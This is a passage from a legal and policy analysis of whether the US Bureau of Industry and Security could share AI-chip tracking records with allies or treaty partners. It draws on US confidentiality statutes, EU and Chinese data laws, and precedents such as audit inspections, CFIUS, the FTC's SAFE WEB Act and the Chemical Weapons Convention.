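Section 301(g) almost certainly governs export filings. The U.S. Code's *Relationship to general census law* (2023) lists the general census provisions that apply to trade data, and section 9 is not among them. Congress added section 301(g) through *Public Law 96-275* (1980) to protect the confidentiality of these filings, which it would have had little reason to do if section 9 already covered them.

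The protection applies to filings "wherever located", which includes a copy in BIS's chip record. Under the regulation that implements the statute, eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, officials may not disclose a filing "to anyone" except the exporter or its agent without the Secretary's authorization. This leaves little room to argue, as one could with section 1761(h), that a confidential handover to a foreign ministry is not "public disclosure". The Secretary or a delegate may release filings in the national interest, with safeguards.

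BIS should therefore get a determination for export filings even if it concludes that section 1761(h) doesn't require one. The same Secretary makes both determinations, so one document can cover them if it cites both provisions.

The regulation also bars exporters from giving the official filing to a foreign government for any purpose. Operator A's parent could show its own inventory to a foreign ministry, but not the filing it made when it shipped the chips.

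The U.S. Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Statistics Security Guidelines for Federal Government Agencies* (2007) describe how the bureau used this power at the time. The bureau's director made the determinations on the Secretary's behalf, and one determination could cover specified data over a set period, which is a helpful precedent for a treaty that requires monthly exchanges. But apart from companies asking for their own data, only Congress and US agencies could get access under the guidelines, so a foreign recipient would be a significant departure.

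The guidelines' confidentiality rule also covered "all their products, amalgamations, and changes", including totals from which someone could work out an individual transaction. If BIS used A's filings to correct the country total, that total would probably be confidential too, because A has 90 percent of the chips. BIS can reduce the problem by using filings only to check what companies report and by keeping the filings out of the chip record.

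### Survey responses and tax returns

Section 1761(h), in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, makes two exceptions to the duty to share enforcement information with other US agencies. The duty does not apply to information that section 9 protects, and officials may disclose tax return information only as the tax code's confidentiality section, 6103, allows.

These exceptions limit what BIS itself can get, even before a foreign government asks for data. BIS normally can't get the economic survey response of A's parent, or the tax return on which the parent wrote off the cost of its chips. A national-interest determination wouldn't change that, because it lifts only the restriction in section 1761(h).

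BIS can ask the company for the same figures directly, since section 6103 protects what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds, not the company's own books. The IRS exchanges return information with foreign tax authorities under tax treaties. Those treaties are a good model for drafters, but they exist to enforce tax laws and can't be used to send chip data abroad.

### How the United States and Canada exchange trade records

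The US-Canada trade data exchange is a rare case of two governments routinely swapping confidential company records in bulk. In 1986 the United States published a trade deficit with Canada of $22.9 billion, while Canada published a surplus of only $11.4 billion. Many US exporters were not filing declarations. *U.S. – Canada Data Exchange*, written by two officials, Mozes and Oberg, for the countries' statistical agencies, reports that the missing exports were worth 22.4 percent of the published figure.

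Customs agencies watch imports more closely than exports, so the two countries agreed to use each other's import records in place of their own export figures. Their customs and statistical agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in July 1987, and the exchange began with data for January 1990.

The agencies chose to send records of individual transactions because totals would have been hard to check. To protect the companies, they withheld importers' names and limited the data to statistical use. The country that supplied the data kept final control over how the other used it. Mozes and Oberg call the memorandum the legal basis for the exchange and write that it created an exception to both countries' confidentiality rules.

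A memorandum between agencies can't override a statute, so the US side also needed authority from Congress. The most likely source is section 302 of title 13, which lets the Secretary of Commerce, with the Treasury's agreement, regulate the confidentiality and disclosure of trade data. Section 301(g) protects export filings, but the United States was sending import records. Under the regulations then in force, Census needed permission from US customs to release those records, and US customs was one of the memorandum's four signatories. Negotiators couldn't copy this arrangement unchanged for chips, because the records they want to share mostly concern exports.

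Because the data could be used only for statistics, export enforcers in both countries, including BIS's predecessor, lost information they needed for their work. More than a decade later the agencies were still only exploring a change, although demand for the data had grown after the September 11 attacks. A chip treaty that limited data to "verification" could create the same problem. If a rival's declaration exposed a smuggling ring, BIS might not be allowed to act on it.

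The exchange also leaves a gap in BIS's own data. Most shipments to Canada are still exempt from export filing, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The United States — Canada Data Exchange* (2011). A chip sold to a Canadian data center may therefore have no filing unless it needed a license. Exporters must file for goods that only pass through Canada, but Mozes and Oberg report that some didn't, partly because they were unlikely to be caught.

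### Customs records

Customs law allows more sharing with foreign governments. Section 1628 of title 19 lets US customs exchange information with foreign customs and law enforcement agencies when necessary for a listed purpose, such as enforcing customs laws, carrying out an international agreement or helping with a comparable foreign investigation. The recipient must promise to keep the information confidential and use it only for the law enforcement purpose it was given for. An agency that breaks this promise can't receive more information.

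If allied customs officers found Operator C's 300 chips in a warehouse, US customs could use this power to give them information from its own records of the shipment. A rival's treaty ministry would not qualify because it is neither a customs nor a law enforcement agency. Most international inspectorates would not qualify either. A rival's customs service might formally qualify, but it would have to promise not to pass the data to the officials who check treaty compliance.

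Section 1628 gives authority to customs, not to BIS. It is unclear whether customs could use it to share an export filing that the Census regulation protects. One argument that it could is that Congress passed section 1628 later, in 1993, and wrote it specifically for foreign agencies. Getting the Secretary's determination as well would avoid the dispute.

### Records that name people

The Privacy Act of 1974 protects US citizens and permanent residents, but not companies or foreigners without permanent residence. It applies when an agency retrieves records by a person's name or another personal identifier. If BIS looks up site records by address and chip logs by serial number, most of the chip record will fall outside the Act, even if an entry mentions the site manager. The Act would cover an index of suspected smugglers.

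An agency needs the person's written consent to disclose a covered record unless an exception applies. The exception for law enforcement requests covers only agencies within or under the control of the United States, so a foreign police force can't use it. Agencies usually rely on the "routine use" exception instead. This exception requires the disclosure to be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must also have described that kind of disclosure in the Federal Register, with at least 30 days for comment before a new use begins.

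BIS should check its published notices before the first foreign request arrives. For a treaty exchange, it could delete the names, since a partner counting chips doesn't need to know who runs the building that houses them. An ally investigating a smuggler does need names, but sharing them is easier to justify as compatible with enforcing export controls.

### European law

If the country in the running example were in the European Union, Operator B might have to refuse BIS's demand for records. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers "data processing services", including those of cloud companies. Article 32, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, requires these companies to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with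 EU or national law.

The ban is narrow. Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *International governmental access to data* that the rules don't cover data held outside the EU and don't prohibit cross-border transfers as such. The ban also applies only if there is a conflict with another law, such as a national rule on trade secrets or critical infrastructure security, and a chip count may not create such a conflict. Operator C would fall outside Article 32 if it used its chips only for its own work, and the article arguably protects customers' data, not a cloud company's own inventory.

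When there is a conflict and no international agreement, the company may comply only if the foreign legal system requires demands to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for instance by being linked to particular suspects. A court in the foreign country must also be able to review the company's objection and take account of the interests that European law protects.

A demand under the June draft could fail on both counts. A standing order for every chip's location is not linked to any suspect, and the draft would extend ECRA's exemption from most judicial review to the chip program. A subpoena under section 1761 would have a better chance, because if the company refuses, BIS has to ask a federal district court to enforce it, and the court can do so only after a hearing. BIS might therefore get B's records for one smuggling case but not for a general register.

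The cleanest solution is an agreement with the EU or the member state. DATUREX's *Recital 101*, a consultancy's copy of the Data Act's preamble, states that foreign demands should be enforceable when they are based on such an agreement. The agreement should also cover onward sharing, because European authorities might accept BIS using the data to catch smugglers but object to BIS sharing it with a rival government.

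BIS could avoid part of the problem through system design. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the servers that ping chips and collect the results. If the collecting server is in Virginia, the log of B's 700 chips is not "held in the Union", although B may still have its own records in Europe. Nvidia requires foreign cloud companies to install Fleet Intelligence under a private contract, so Article 32's test for foreign government demands would apply only once an agency asked for the data.

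For personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. A foreign agency's order does not by itself justify a transfer, and the operator needs a legal basis in European law. Serial numbers and ping times would rarely count as personal data, but an auditor's name would, as would a usage record showing which employee started a job. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so operators will have good reason to remove names before sending data. The GDPR also covers onward transfers, and an operator may insist on written limits before giving BIS the data.

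### China's Data Security Law

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organizations and people in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. It makes no exception for harmless data or for companies that want to cooperate. In serious cases, the authorities can fine violators up to 5 million yuan and suspend their business.

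BIS investigates export crimes, so it may count as a law enforcement body. The article matters most for chips that the US has licensed for sale to China, but it can also affect chips elsewhere. For example, if Operator C had a Chinese parent that kept C's inventory list on a server in Shanghai, the parent would need approval before sending it to BIS.

US law would not necessarily excuse a company that withheld data to comply with Chinese law. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop an American court from ordering a party under its jurisdiction to produce evidence. The company could then face penalties in one country or the other. BIS can also refuse further licenses to a customer that won't report, but it would still have no data about the chips the customer already has.

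Article 36 also provides for Beijing to handle foreign requests under treaties China has joined. If China were the treaty partner, the agreement could supply the approval for the records it covers, and negotiators should write that approval expressly into the text.

### What the June draft does about foreign data laws

Huizenga's draft leaves Commerce to deal with foreign data laws. Commerce must explain in its proposed regulations how the rules can apply in countries that have data privacy laws or that require companies to keep certain data inside the country (data localization). Huizenga adds that Commerce should provide "flexibility if such laws require novel or flexible approaches."

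Commerce could use that flexibility to accept a yearly audit from an operator that can't send daily logs abroad, or to let the operator keep the logs in its own country and report only whether each chip passed. But the clause doesn't release companies from European or Chinese law, which Congress has no power to do. It also covers only how companies comply, so it doesn't authorize Commerce to share the data it receives.

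Each accommodation reduces what a treaty partner could later obtain. If B reported only that 700 chips had passed, BIS could confirm B's part of the country total but would have no chip logs to send. That may be acceptable, and it would also spare BIS much of the trouble with trade secrets. But negotiators need to know about it before they promise another government complete logs.

### Data that came from another government

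Under originator control, a government that receives information from another government must get the supplier's consent before sharing it with a third. The rule usually comes from the agreement under which the data was shared, and it can cover unclassified as well as classified data. One version is the clause in the US-Canada memorandum that gave the supplying country the final say.

Suppose an ally tells BIS in confidence that it has found 250 unreported chips in the example country, so BIS raises its estimate of the total from 10,000 to 10,250. If BIS reported 10,000 to the rival in January and 10,250 in February, the rival could guess that someone had found 250 chips. But if BIS kept reporting 10,000, it would be giving the rival, its treaty partner, a number it believed to be wrong.

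The ally's consent would solve this, and BIS should ask for it early, because a refusal could leave the United States unable to keep its treaty promise. The treaty could also define the total as the number of chips that companies have reported. BIS could then truthfully give 10,000 as the total while the ally finished its investigation. Either way, BIS should label each entry with its source and conditions, so that an official preparing a reply can easily identify and leave out the ally's 250 chips.

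### Tracing the data in the running example

For the rival's request, the table assumes that the country is in the EU and that BIS has already satisfied section 1761(h) and the Trade Secrets Act.

| Kind of data | Source | Further consent or authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Country totals | Company reports, perhaps corrected with export filings or an ally's figures | A determination under section 301(g) if filings shaped the total; the ally's consent if its figures did |
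| Site records | A's parent, Operator B and C's auditor, perhaps with US customs records | Deletion of names, or a Privacy Act exception where the Act applies; section 1628 does not let US customs send its records to a treaty ministry |
| Chip logs | The server that collects B's pings; C's auditor | None if the log was created in the United States; for logs held in the EU, an agreement or a demand that meets Article 32 where it applies, plus any limits on onward sharing |
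| Usage records | The operators, voluntarily | Removal of personal data, or a GDPR basis for sending it; any consent that B's contracts with its customers require |

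## Learn from statutes that added foreign sharing later

Other US agencies have held company files that foreign counterparts wanted but that no statute clearly let them share. Congress later allowed sharing for audit inspections, foreign-investment reviews, consumer fraud cases and antitrust evidence. These changes came 8 to 32 years after Congress wrote the secrecy rules, though for much of that time few foreign governments were asking. The new powers differ mainly in what must happen before an agency can share. Only the power to share antitrust evidence requires a formal agreement first, and just one country appears to have signed one.

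### Audit inspections

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US markets. Many of those firms are abroad, and inspectors have to read their working papers, which contain their clients' business secrets.

The act kept inspection files from the public but let the board share them with certain US authorities, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), bank regulators and state accountancy boards. It named no foreign authority. Daniel Goelzer, then the board's acting chairman, told a House subcommittee that very few countries had a similar body when Congress wrote the list (Goelzer 2010, *Statement of Daniel L. Goelzer*). By 2010 more than 30 countries had one, but the board still understood the list to exclude them all. Unlike section 1761(h), the audit law had no national-interest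 exception.

The omission caused few problems until Europe changed its own law. From June 29, 2008, European regulators could give audit papers only to foreign authorities that the European Commission had judged adequate, and only under reciprocal arrangements, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 September 2010* (2010). The PCAOB couldn't reciprocate, and in February 2009 the EU stopped joint inspections until the two sides settled the question. Twenty inspections of European firms planned for that year did not happen. Accountancy Age's *Barnier* quotes Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner in charge, calling for "reciprocal access to confidential information".

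The PCAOB (2010) reported that it had scheduled inspections in 27 foreign jurisdictions in 2009 but carried them out in only 15. In May 2010 it published a list of more than 400 foreign companies that traded on US markets but whose auditors it could not inspect. Those auditors were in China, Hong Kong, Switzerland and 18 EU countries, according to its announcement.

A power to share would not have removed all of those obstacles. Goelzer testified that the Swiss objected largely to the board passing what it learned to other US agencies, such as the Justice Department, and that China objected mainly on grounds of national sovereignty.

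Congress added the power in section 981 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. The text, headed *Authority to Share Certain Information with Foreign Authorities*, lets the board give inspection and investigation files to a foreign audit regulator "at the discretion of the Board" under these conditions:

- The files relate to an accounting firm that the foreign regulator also has power to inspect or discipline.
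- The board finds that sharing is necessary to protect investors or carry out the act, and that it is appropriate.
- The foreign regulator gives whatever assurances of confidentiality the board requests.
- The foreign regulator describes its information systems and controls, and its country's laws on access to information.

The files also remain "confidential and privileged in the hands of the Board" after it shares them. This protects the board against the argument that it gave up a file's confidentiality in the United States by sharing it abroad.

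Six weeks after Dodd-Frank became law, the European Commission declared the PCAOB adequate. It is doubtful that section 981 led to this decision, because the Commission still wrote that the PCAOB could not transfer papers under US law and relied on the SEC to pass them on. Either the Commission's text was out of date or the SEC route was good enough. In an October 2010 update, the PCAOB (2010) described its inability to share as only one of the obstacles that foreign regulators had cited. No European agreement was ready, and the two sides were still arguing about data protection and how to run joint inspections. Some European regulators wanted the Americans to rely on European inspections instead of coming to inspect.

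The board also applied pressure that month by announcing that it would stop routinely approving new registrations from firms in countries where it couldn't inspect.

Britain was the first to sign, in January 2011. The PCAOB had inspected firms there from 2005 to 2008 before losing access, and it said the amendment removed one obstacle. Its list of cooperative arrangements shows eight first-time agreements in 2011, including those with Switzerland, Japan and the Netherlands. Germany followed in 2012 and France in 2013. The board became able to inspect every registered firm in Europe that audits US-listed companies only when Belgium signed in April 2021, according to the PCAOB (2021).

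China held out until August 2022, even though the offer of reciprocal information had been available for twelve years. By then Congress had passed a separate law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors.

The foreign side of these arrangements can also expire. The Commission's 2010 decision lapsed in July 2013 and needed renewing. France's agreement expired in 2019, and the two regulators did not replace it until 2021, according to the PCAOB's announcement.

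For chips, the main lesson is that a secrecy rule can deprive the US agency of access. BIS needs foreign governments to let its inspectors in, and some will ask what they get in return. But section 981 is a narrow model. In the running example, a copy of it would let BIS send site records and chip logs to the country where the three operators are, if that country regulated them, but not to the rival, which has no authority over them.

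### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. The review system dates from 1988. Until 2018, its confidentiality rule, preserved in the U.S. Code (2017), exempted companies' filings from FOIA and provided that none of them "may be made public". The rule made exceptions for legal proceedings and for Congress, but not for foreign governments.

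That wording closely follows the merger law that two appeals courts had read in 1985 as barring confidential sharing with state attorneys general. A cautious Treasury lawyer would have had good reason to think it also barred sharing with an allied ministry. So if a buyer with ties to a hostile army approached an American chip designer and then a British one, CFIUS might have been unable to show the British government the buyer's US filing.

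It is hard to tell how often that happened because the Treasury Department treats even the existence of a filing as confidential. Outsiders therefore also know little about how Treasury has used its new power since 2018.

The current U.S. Code lets CFIUS disclose information to "any foreign governmental entity of a United States ally or partner". The information must be important to the committee's national security analysis or actions, and only the chair can authorize its disclosure. Disclosure is limited to what national security requires, with appropriate protection for confidential and classified material. The chair "should", but does not have to, set up a formal process for these exchanges, with regular meetings and sharing about particular technologies and the companies acquiring them.

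Treasury explains that strict confidentiality encourages companies to file, which matters because many filings are voluntary. Congress evidently thought companies would keep filing even if allied governments might see the results.

Congress passed this reform in the same law as ECRA, in August 2018. The two confidentiality rules stand in neighboring parts of it:

| | Foreign-investment review, 50 U.S.C. 4565(c) | ECRA, section 1761(h) |
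|---|---|---|
| Basic ban | Filings may not "be made public" | Officials must withhold information from "public disclosure" |
| Foreign governments | Allies and partners | Not named as recipients |
| State and local governments | Any domestic governmental entity | Not named as recipients |
| Company's consent | Permits disclosure | Not mentioned |
| General exception | None | Any release the Secretary finds to be in the national interest |
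| Conditions on a foreign recipient | Appropriate confidentiality and classification requirements | None |

A company that opposed sharing would argue that Congress let officials send investment filings to allies and chose not to do the same for export data.

The last two rows weaken that argument. The investment rule had no general exception, so officials needed a specific one for every new recipient. ECRA already had an exception broad enough to cover any recipient, so Congress had less reason to add a list. The two texts also have different origins. Section 1761(h) is based on a 1979 law that the Justice Department, in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, had interpreted as barring disclosure to the public but not to other federal agencies.

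The law on weapons exports borrows its confidentiality procedure, including the national-interest exception, from the 1979 act. Under the State Department regulation in the eCFR, the Secretary of State has made a standing determination that giving information to foreign governments "for law enforcement or regulatory purposes" is in the national interest. The State Department therefore did not treat the lack of a foreign-sharing clause as a ban, although it thought a determination was worth making.

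Comparing the two 2018 texts therefore gives BIS another reason to get a determination, but it doesn't show that Congress forbade sharing once BIS has one. The arms rule also suggests that the Commerce Secretary could make a standing determination for a class of requests, such as serial-number checks for allied customs services. It would be a stretch to describe a rival's treaty verification as law enforcement or regulation.

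In December 2025, Congress enacted a law on American investment in sensitive technology abroad that included the "ally or partner" language from the start, as the U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure* shows. Huizenga's chip draft, written six months later, borrowed section 1761(h) instead. If Congress enacts the draft unchanged, opponents of sharing will be able to cite the 2025 law as a second example of Congress using that language when it wanted to.

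### Consumer fraud

The FTC also investigates scams, many of them run by people who operate across borders. Since 1980 its statute had protected the documents it obtains through compulsory demands but let it share them with federal and state law enforcement, though not with foreign agencies. An FTC lawyer could obtain the bank records of a telemarketer in Canada who was defrauding Americans but be unable to give them to Canadian authorities, who were better placed to shut the operation down.

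Congress changed this 26 years later with the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006. The FTC may now give protected material to a foreign law enforcement agency if the agency certifies in writing that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for official law enforcement. The agency must also explain its legal basis for keeping the material confidential. The investigation must generally concern fraud, deception, or conduct much like what the FTC polices. In most cases, the FTC may not share the material with agencies from countries that the Secretary of State has found to have repeatedly supported terrorism.

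The certification can be part of a standing agreement, but a letter for a single case is enough. The act also lets the FTC gather new evidence for a foreign agency. It exempts from FOIA the material that foreign agencies send in confidence, which gives them a reason to send files as well as request them.

By 2020 the FTC had reported answering more than 100 foreign requests for information, so this is the case-by-case power with the clearest record of use. That is a small number compared with the millions of fraud complaints the agency receives, but a single file can be enough to end a large scheme.

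Congress originally set the act to expire seven years after enactment, so it has had to renew it. In 2012 it extended the act to September 2020. Next TV's *House Reauthorizes SAFE WEB Act* reports a House panel's vote on the next extension bill, which also required the FTC to report on its use of the act and on any litigation in foreign courts. The bill became law in October 2020. The act now appears to expire on September 30, 2027, so the FTC could lose the power in less than ten months unless Congress renews the act.

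An expiry date makes a new sharing power easier to accept, because skeptics know they will get another vote and, if the statute requires reporting, some evidence to inform it. An expiry date suits occasional requests from allies but is a poor fit for a treaty. If Congress enacted a seven-year chip-sharing power in December 2026, it would expire in December 2033. A ten-year exchange that began in 2029 would need authority until 2039, so the other side would have to trust a future Congress to renew the power for the last five years or more.

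### Antitrust evidence

Price-fixing cartels often meet in one country, keep records in a second and overcharge customers in a third. The US signed its first formal antitrust cooperation agreement with another country in 1976, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Experience with International Antitrust Enforcement Cooperation*. But such agreements could not override the statutes that protected companies' documents. The main statute for the Justice Department's civil investigations dates from 1962. US officials could discuss a case with a foreign counterpart, but they generally couldn't hand over material a company had been compelled to produce unless the company consented.

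This also limited what Americans could get in return. When the FTC announced the first agreement under the new law, its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, said that effective enforcement often requires evidence from more than one country.

The *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act* (1994) lets the Justice Department and the FTC gather evidence for a foreign antitrust authority and share it, but only "in accordance with an antitrust mutual assistance agreement in effect under this Act". Laudati and Friedbacher's *Trading Secrets* called these agreements a "second generation" that would cover confidential information, unlike earlier ones such as the 1991 agreement between the US and the EU.

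An agreement must promise reciprocity and protect the evidence about as well as US law does. US officials must publish a proposed agreement for comment before it takes effect. Even once the agreement is in effect, the partner has no right to the evidence. It must send each request for investigative help to the Attorney General, "who may deny the request in whole or in part", and officials must check that helping is in the US public interest.

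In 1999, five years after Congress passed the act, Australia signed an agreement under it. According to the Justice Department, the two countries can exchange information in civil and criminal cases, even if the conduct is illegal in only one of them. No other country appears to have signed an agreement under the act since. In 2020 the US agreed on a framework with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom that included a model for future agreements, so the agencies were still trying to add a second partner 26 years after the act.

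Several things kept the number down, and it is hard to rank them.

The partner country needs its own statute, because it can't promise reciprocity if its law forbids sharing. Australia already had mutual-assistance legislation, and its antitrust agreement with the United States relies on it. Many other countries had no similar law, and their companies had little reason to lobby for one, since under US antitrust law executives can go to prison and customers can sue for triple damages.

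The act also seemed to require each agreement to let the recipient use antitrust evidence for other kinds of law enforcement in narrow circumstances, which foreign governments disliked. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review the antitrust laws, recommended clarifying that agreements did not need such a term. The Swiss had a similar worry about audit papers reaching the Justice Department.

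An agreement also offered less than it seemed to, because Congress excluded the confidential filings that companies make before large mergers. Antitrust authorities most often work on the same case at the same time when they review mergers, but companies usually waive confidentiality in those cases because they want compatible decisions quickly. In criminal cartel cases, prosecutors can often use general treaties on legal assistance. A foreign government that could get most of what it needed through waivers and those treaties had little reason to spend years negotiating an agreement.

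Chip smugglers won't sign waivers. If Congress copied the antitrust act and an ally had not yet signed an agreement, the ally's customs service would have no substitute for one when it found Operator C's 300 chips in a warehouse. Under a rule like the FTC's, the customs service could send BIS a written certification and a list of serial numbers that week.

The antitrust law's requirement of an agreement makes more sense when the foreign government is a rival. Nobody would trust a rival's letter promising confidentiality, and negotiators would have to write a detailed agreement anyway, so Congress can reasonably require one before officials send a rival 10,000 chip records. Congress made a mistake in 1994 by requiring an agreement with every country and for every file.

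### Whether Congress can afford to wait

Supporters of a simple chip mandate can cite this history to argue that foreign sharing should wait. Congress did eventually add each power, and a sharing clause could delay or defeat the first mandate statute if it frightened chip companies.

| Law | Secrecy rule | Sharing added | Gap | Is an agreement required first? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
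| Audit inspections | 2002 | 2010 | 8 years | No, but the recipient must give assurances | Eight first agreements in 2011; all of Europe by 2021 |
| Foreign-investment review | 1988 | 2018 | 30 years | No | Mostly hidden |
| Consumer fraud | 1980 | 2006 | 26 years | No, a written certification is enough | More than 100 requests answered by 2020 |
| Antitrust | 1962 | 1994 | 32 years | Yes | One agreement, with Australia |

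The length of these gaps overstates the harm of leaving foreign sharing out of the first statute. The PCAOB went without foreign sharing for eight years, but Europe's reciprocity rule was only 25 months old when Congress responded, and Britain signed an agreement six months later. The rest of the delay, which lasted a decade in Belgium's case, had other causes. The board was also able to cooperate with foreign regulators before Congress acted. It signed agreements with Australia in 2007 and Singapore in 2008, and in 2009 it carried out 29 inspections jointly with local regulators.

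But the audit law was unusually easy to amend. Goelzer told Congress that investors and the accounting profession both supported the change, and a large financial reform bill was already moving. Chip companies would probably tolerate serial-number checks for allies, but they would fight a bill to send site records to a rival. The sample is also biased, because all four laws are ones that Congress eventually amended. They can't show how many agencies are still waiting for an amendment.

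If BIS followed the audit timetable, a foreign government might refuse inspectors access in early 2028, soon after the mandate took effect, and Congress might respond in early 2030. By then, the older chip logs would have lost most of their value to investigators, and sharing the more sensitive records from those two years could expose the US government to takings claims.

That delay would be more of an inconvenience than a serious obstacle for an ally investigating smugglers, because the Secretary can already make a national-interest determination for each request. Congress could also easily avoid the delay by copying the "ally or partner" formula from its 2025 investment law, with very little political difficulty. BIS could then offer to share data in return when it asked to send inspectors.

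A treaty with a rival is different, because Congress can't sensibly decide in 2026 what a rival should receive under terms nobody has negotiated. Congress would probably have to pass a law to carry out the treaty anyway, and could add the sharing power then. Waiting is risky, though, because a treaty might need the data from its first day. If a rival had to wait two years for American site records, it probably wouldn't hand over its own in the meantime.

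## Learn from statutes that authorized treaty sharing from the start

Congress has sometimes used the same law to make companies report data and to authorize sharing it under a treaty. It did so for chemical companies in 1998 and for civilian nuclear companies in 2006, both times after the United States had signed the agreement that called for the data. A chip reporting mandate would come before any agreement, so the tax code is a better model. One sentence in it lets the IRS share taxpayers' information under whatever exchange agreements the government has, including ones signed long after Congress wrote that sentence. The chemical and nuclear laws are more useful for the protections that could be attached to such a sentence.

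### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members, including Russia and China. Many chemicals that can be used in weapons are also used to make plastics and pesticides, so members must declare the commercial plants that make or use them above set amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives the declarations and sends inspectors to check them. BIS, which would hold the chip record, collects the declarations from American companies, so it already runs a program that sends company data to an international body.

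The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 protects "confidential business information". The U.S. Code definition covers trade secrets and privileged commercial or financial information, and gives examples such as chemical structures, plant designs and anything that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes.

BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the regulation that applies the definition, has a table showing which fields on the reporting forms are confidential. For many chemicals, every field on the form about the chemical is confidential, but nothing on the form identifying the site is. A company has to justify secrecy only for information it adds that the table doesn't cover, by explaining how disclosure would hurt its competitive position.

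BIS could write a similar table for chips before any foreign government asks for data. That table would have to protect more information, because the Ninth Circuit has treated even the names of licensed exporters as confidential under the export laws.

The act bars officials from releasing this information under FOIA, but the U.S. Code lists several recipients who can still get it:

- The OPCW's staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, and other treaty members. Officials "shall" give them information in accordance with the convention.
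- Congressional committees with jurisdiction, if the chair or senior minority member asks in writing.
- Other federal agencies, to enforce the act "or any other law".
- Anyone else, if the government determines that disclosure is in the national interest.

The national-interest exception resembles the one in section 1761(h), but it requires the government to give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, unless security or law enforcement needs prevent it. BIS's regulation applies this exception to FOIA requests. A company therefore usually gets notice before a FOIA requester receives its file, but not each time the file goes to The Hague. Omitting that notice is reasonable for a yearly report, because the company knew when it filled in the form that the report would go there.

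The act names the foreign recipients, so sharing with the Technical Secretariat doesn't depend on whether it is part of "the public". A US official who knowingly leaks the information faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The penalty also covers former officials and leaks to people abroad.

BIS's treatment of one small category of chemical data offers evidence in the dispute over section 1761(h). Companies must notify BIS before they export any amount of the most dangerous listed chemicals. BIS protects those notices under the export-control secrecy rules, not the 1998 act's definition, yet the United States still sends facility information from them to the Technical Secretariat. BIS evidently doesn't think the export rules forbid a confidential transfer to a treaty body. But the convention requires this transfer and the 1998 act arguably authorizes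 it, so the practice is weaker evidence for sharing that neither a treaty nor a statute supports.

### One declaration, from factory to The Hague

Suppose a plant in Texas made 500 metric tons of phosgene in 2025. Phosgene was a battlefield gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The plant must declare its production because it exceeds 30 metric tons a year.

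According to eCFR's *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 3 Declarations, Reports, and Amendments*, the plant has until February 28, 2026 to file. It sends BIS a certification and separate forms about the site, the plant and the chemical. Only the form about the chemical contains information that BIS automatically treats as confidential. Because the convention uses broad ranges for Schedule 3 production, the plant reports 200 to 1,000 tons and never discloses the figure of 500.

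According to BIS's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, BIS staff check the forms for completeness and accuracy and compile them into a report. The State Department, the US "National Authority" for the convention, then forwards the report to the OPCW. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists which countries had filed by March 31.

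The United States marks all facility information "protected", the middle of the OPCW's three confidentiality levels. The country supplying the information has the final say over its level, according to the OPCW's handbook for national officials, OPCW (2008).

Under the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW Secretariat also routinely provides annual declarations to other members so that they can judge each other's compliance. The Russian and Chinese governments may therefore receive the Texas plant's production range. Each government must handle the information according to its confidentiality marking and, if asked, explain how it does so.

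Inspectors may then visit the plant to verify the declaration. A Commerce team escorts them, and the company can cover or remove confidential items unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them during the job and for five years afterward. The Secretariat must ask for only the data it needs and, where practical, store it in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

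If an inspector leaks the plant's secrets anyway, the annex exempts the OPCW from liability, so Congress let the company bring a takings claim against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. The claim can cover the actions of an OPCW employee or a US official, and the government can't claim sovereign immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, and the State Department uses that time to seek redress abroad. If the company then makes an initial showing that someone divulged its information without authorization, the government has to disprove the claim.

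The government can try to recover the money from those responsible. Congress prescribed sanctions of at least ten years for a foreign person whose leak led to a judgment against the United States, and at least five years for a country that knowingly encouraged such a leak. The president can waive the sanctions on a country. Those sanctions would deter an ally more than a rival, because several of them cut off arms sales, military aid and economic assistance that a rival doesn't receive.

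A similar route would only partly help chip companies with the problem in *Monsanto*. It is written for leaks, so a company would have trouble using it if its site records went to a rival exactly as the treaty allowed.

### The Senate's conditions

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions that bind the president (U.S. Senate, 1997). In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement all of them. Several concern what information the OPCW can obtain and what happens if it fails to protect that information.

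**Business secrets.** If the president finds that an OPCW employee willfully disclosed a US company's confidential information and caused it a loss, he must tell Congress within 30 days. The OPCW's director-general then has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity from prosecution and lawsuits. If he does not, the United States withholds half of its yearly contribution until he does or the company is satisfied.

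**Intelligence.** The United States may not give intelligence to the OPCW until the president certifies that procedures exist to protect sources and methods. US intelligence agencies must approve every release, no matter how thoroughly the material has been edited. The director of central intelligence could waive these requirements only for one release or document at a time. These rules are stricter than the general rule for United Nations bodies.

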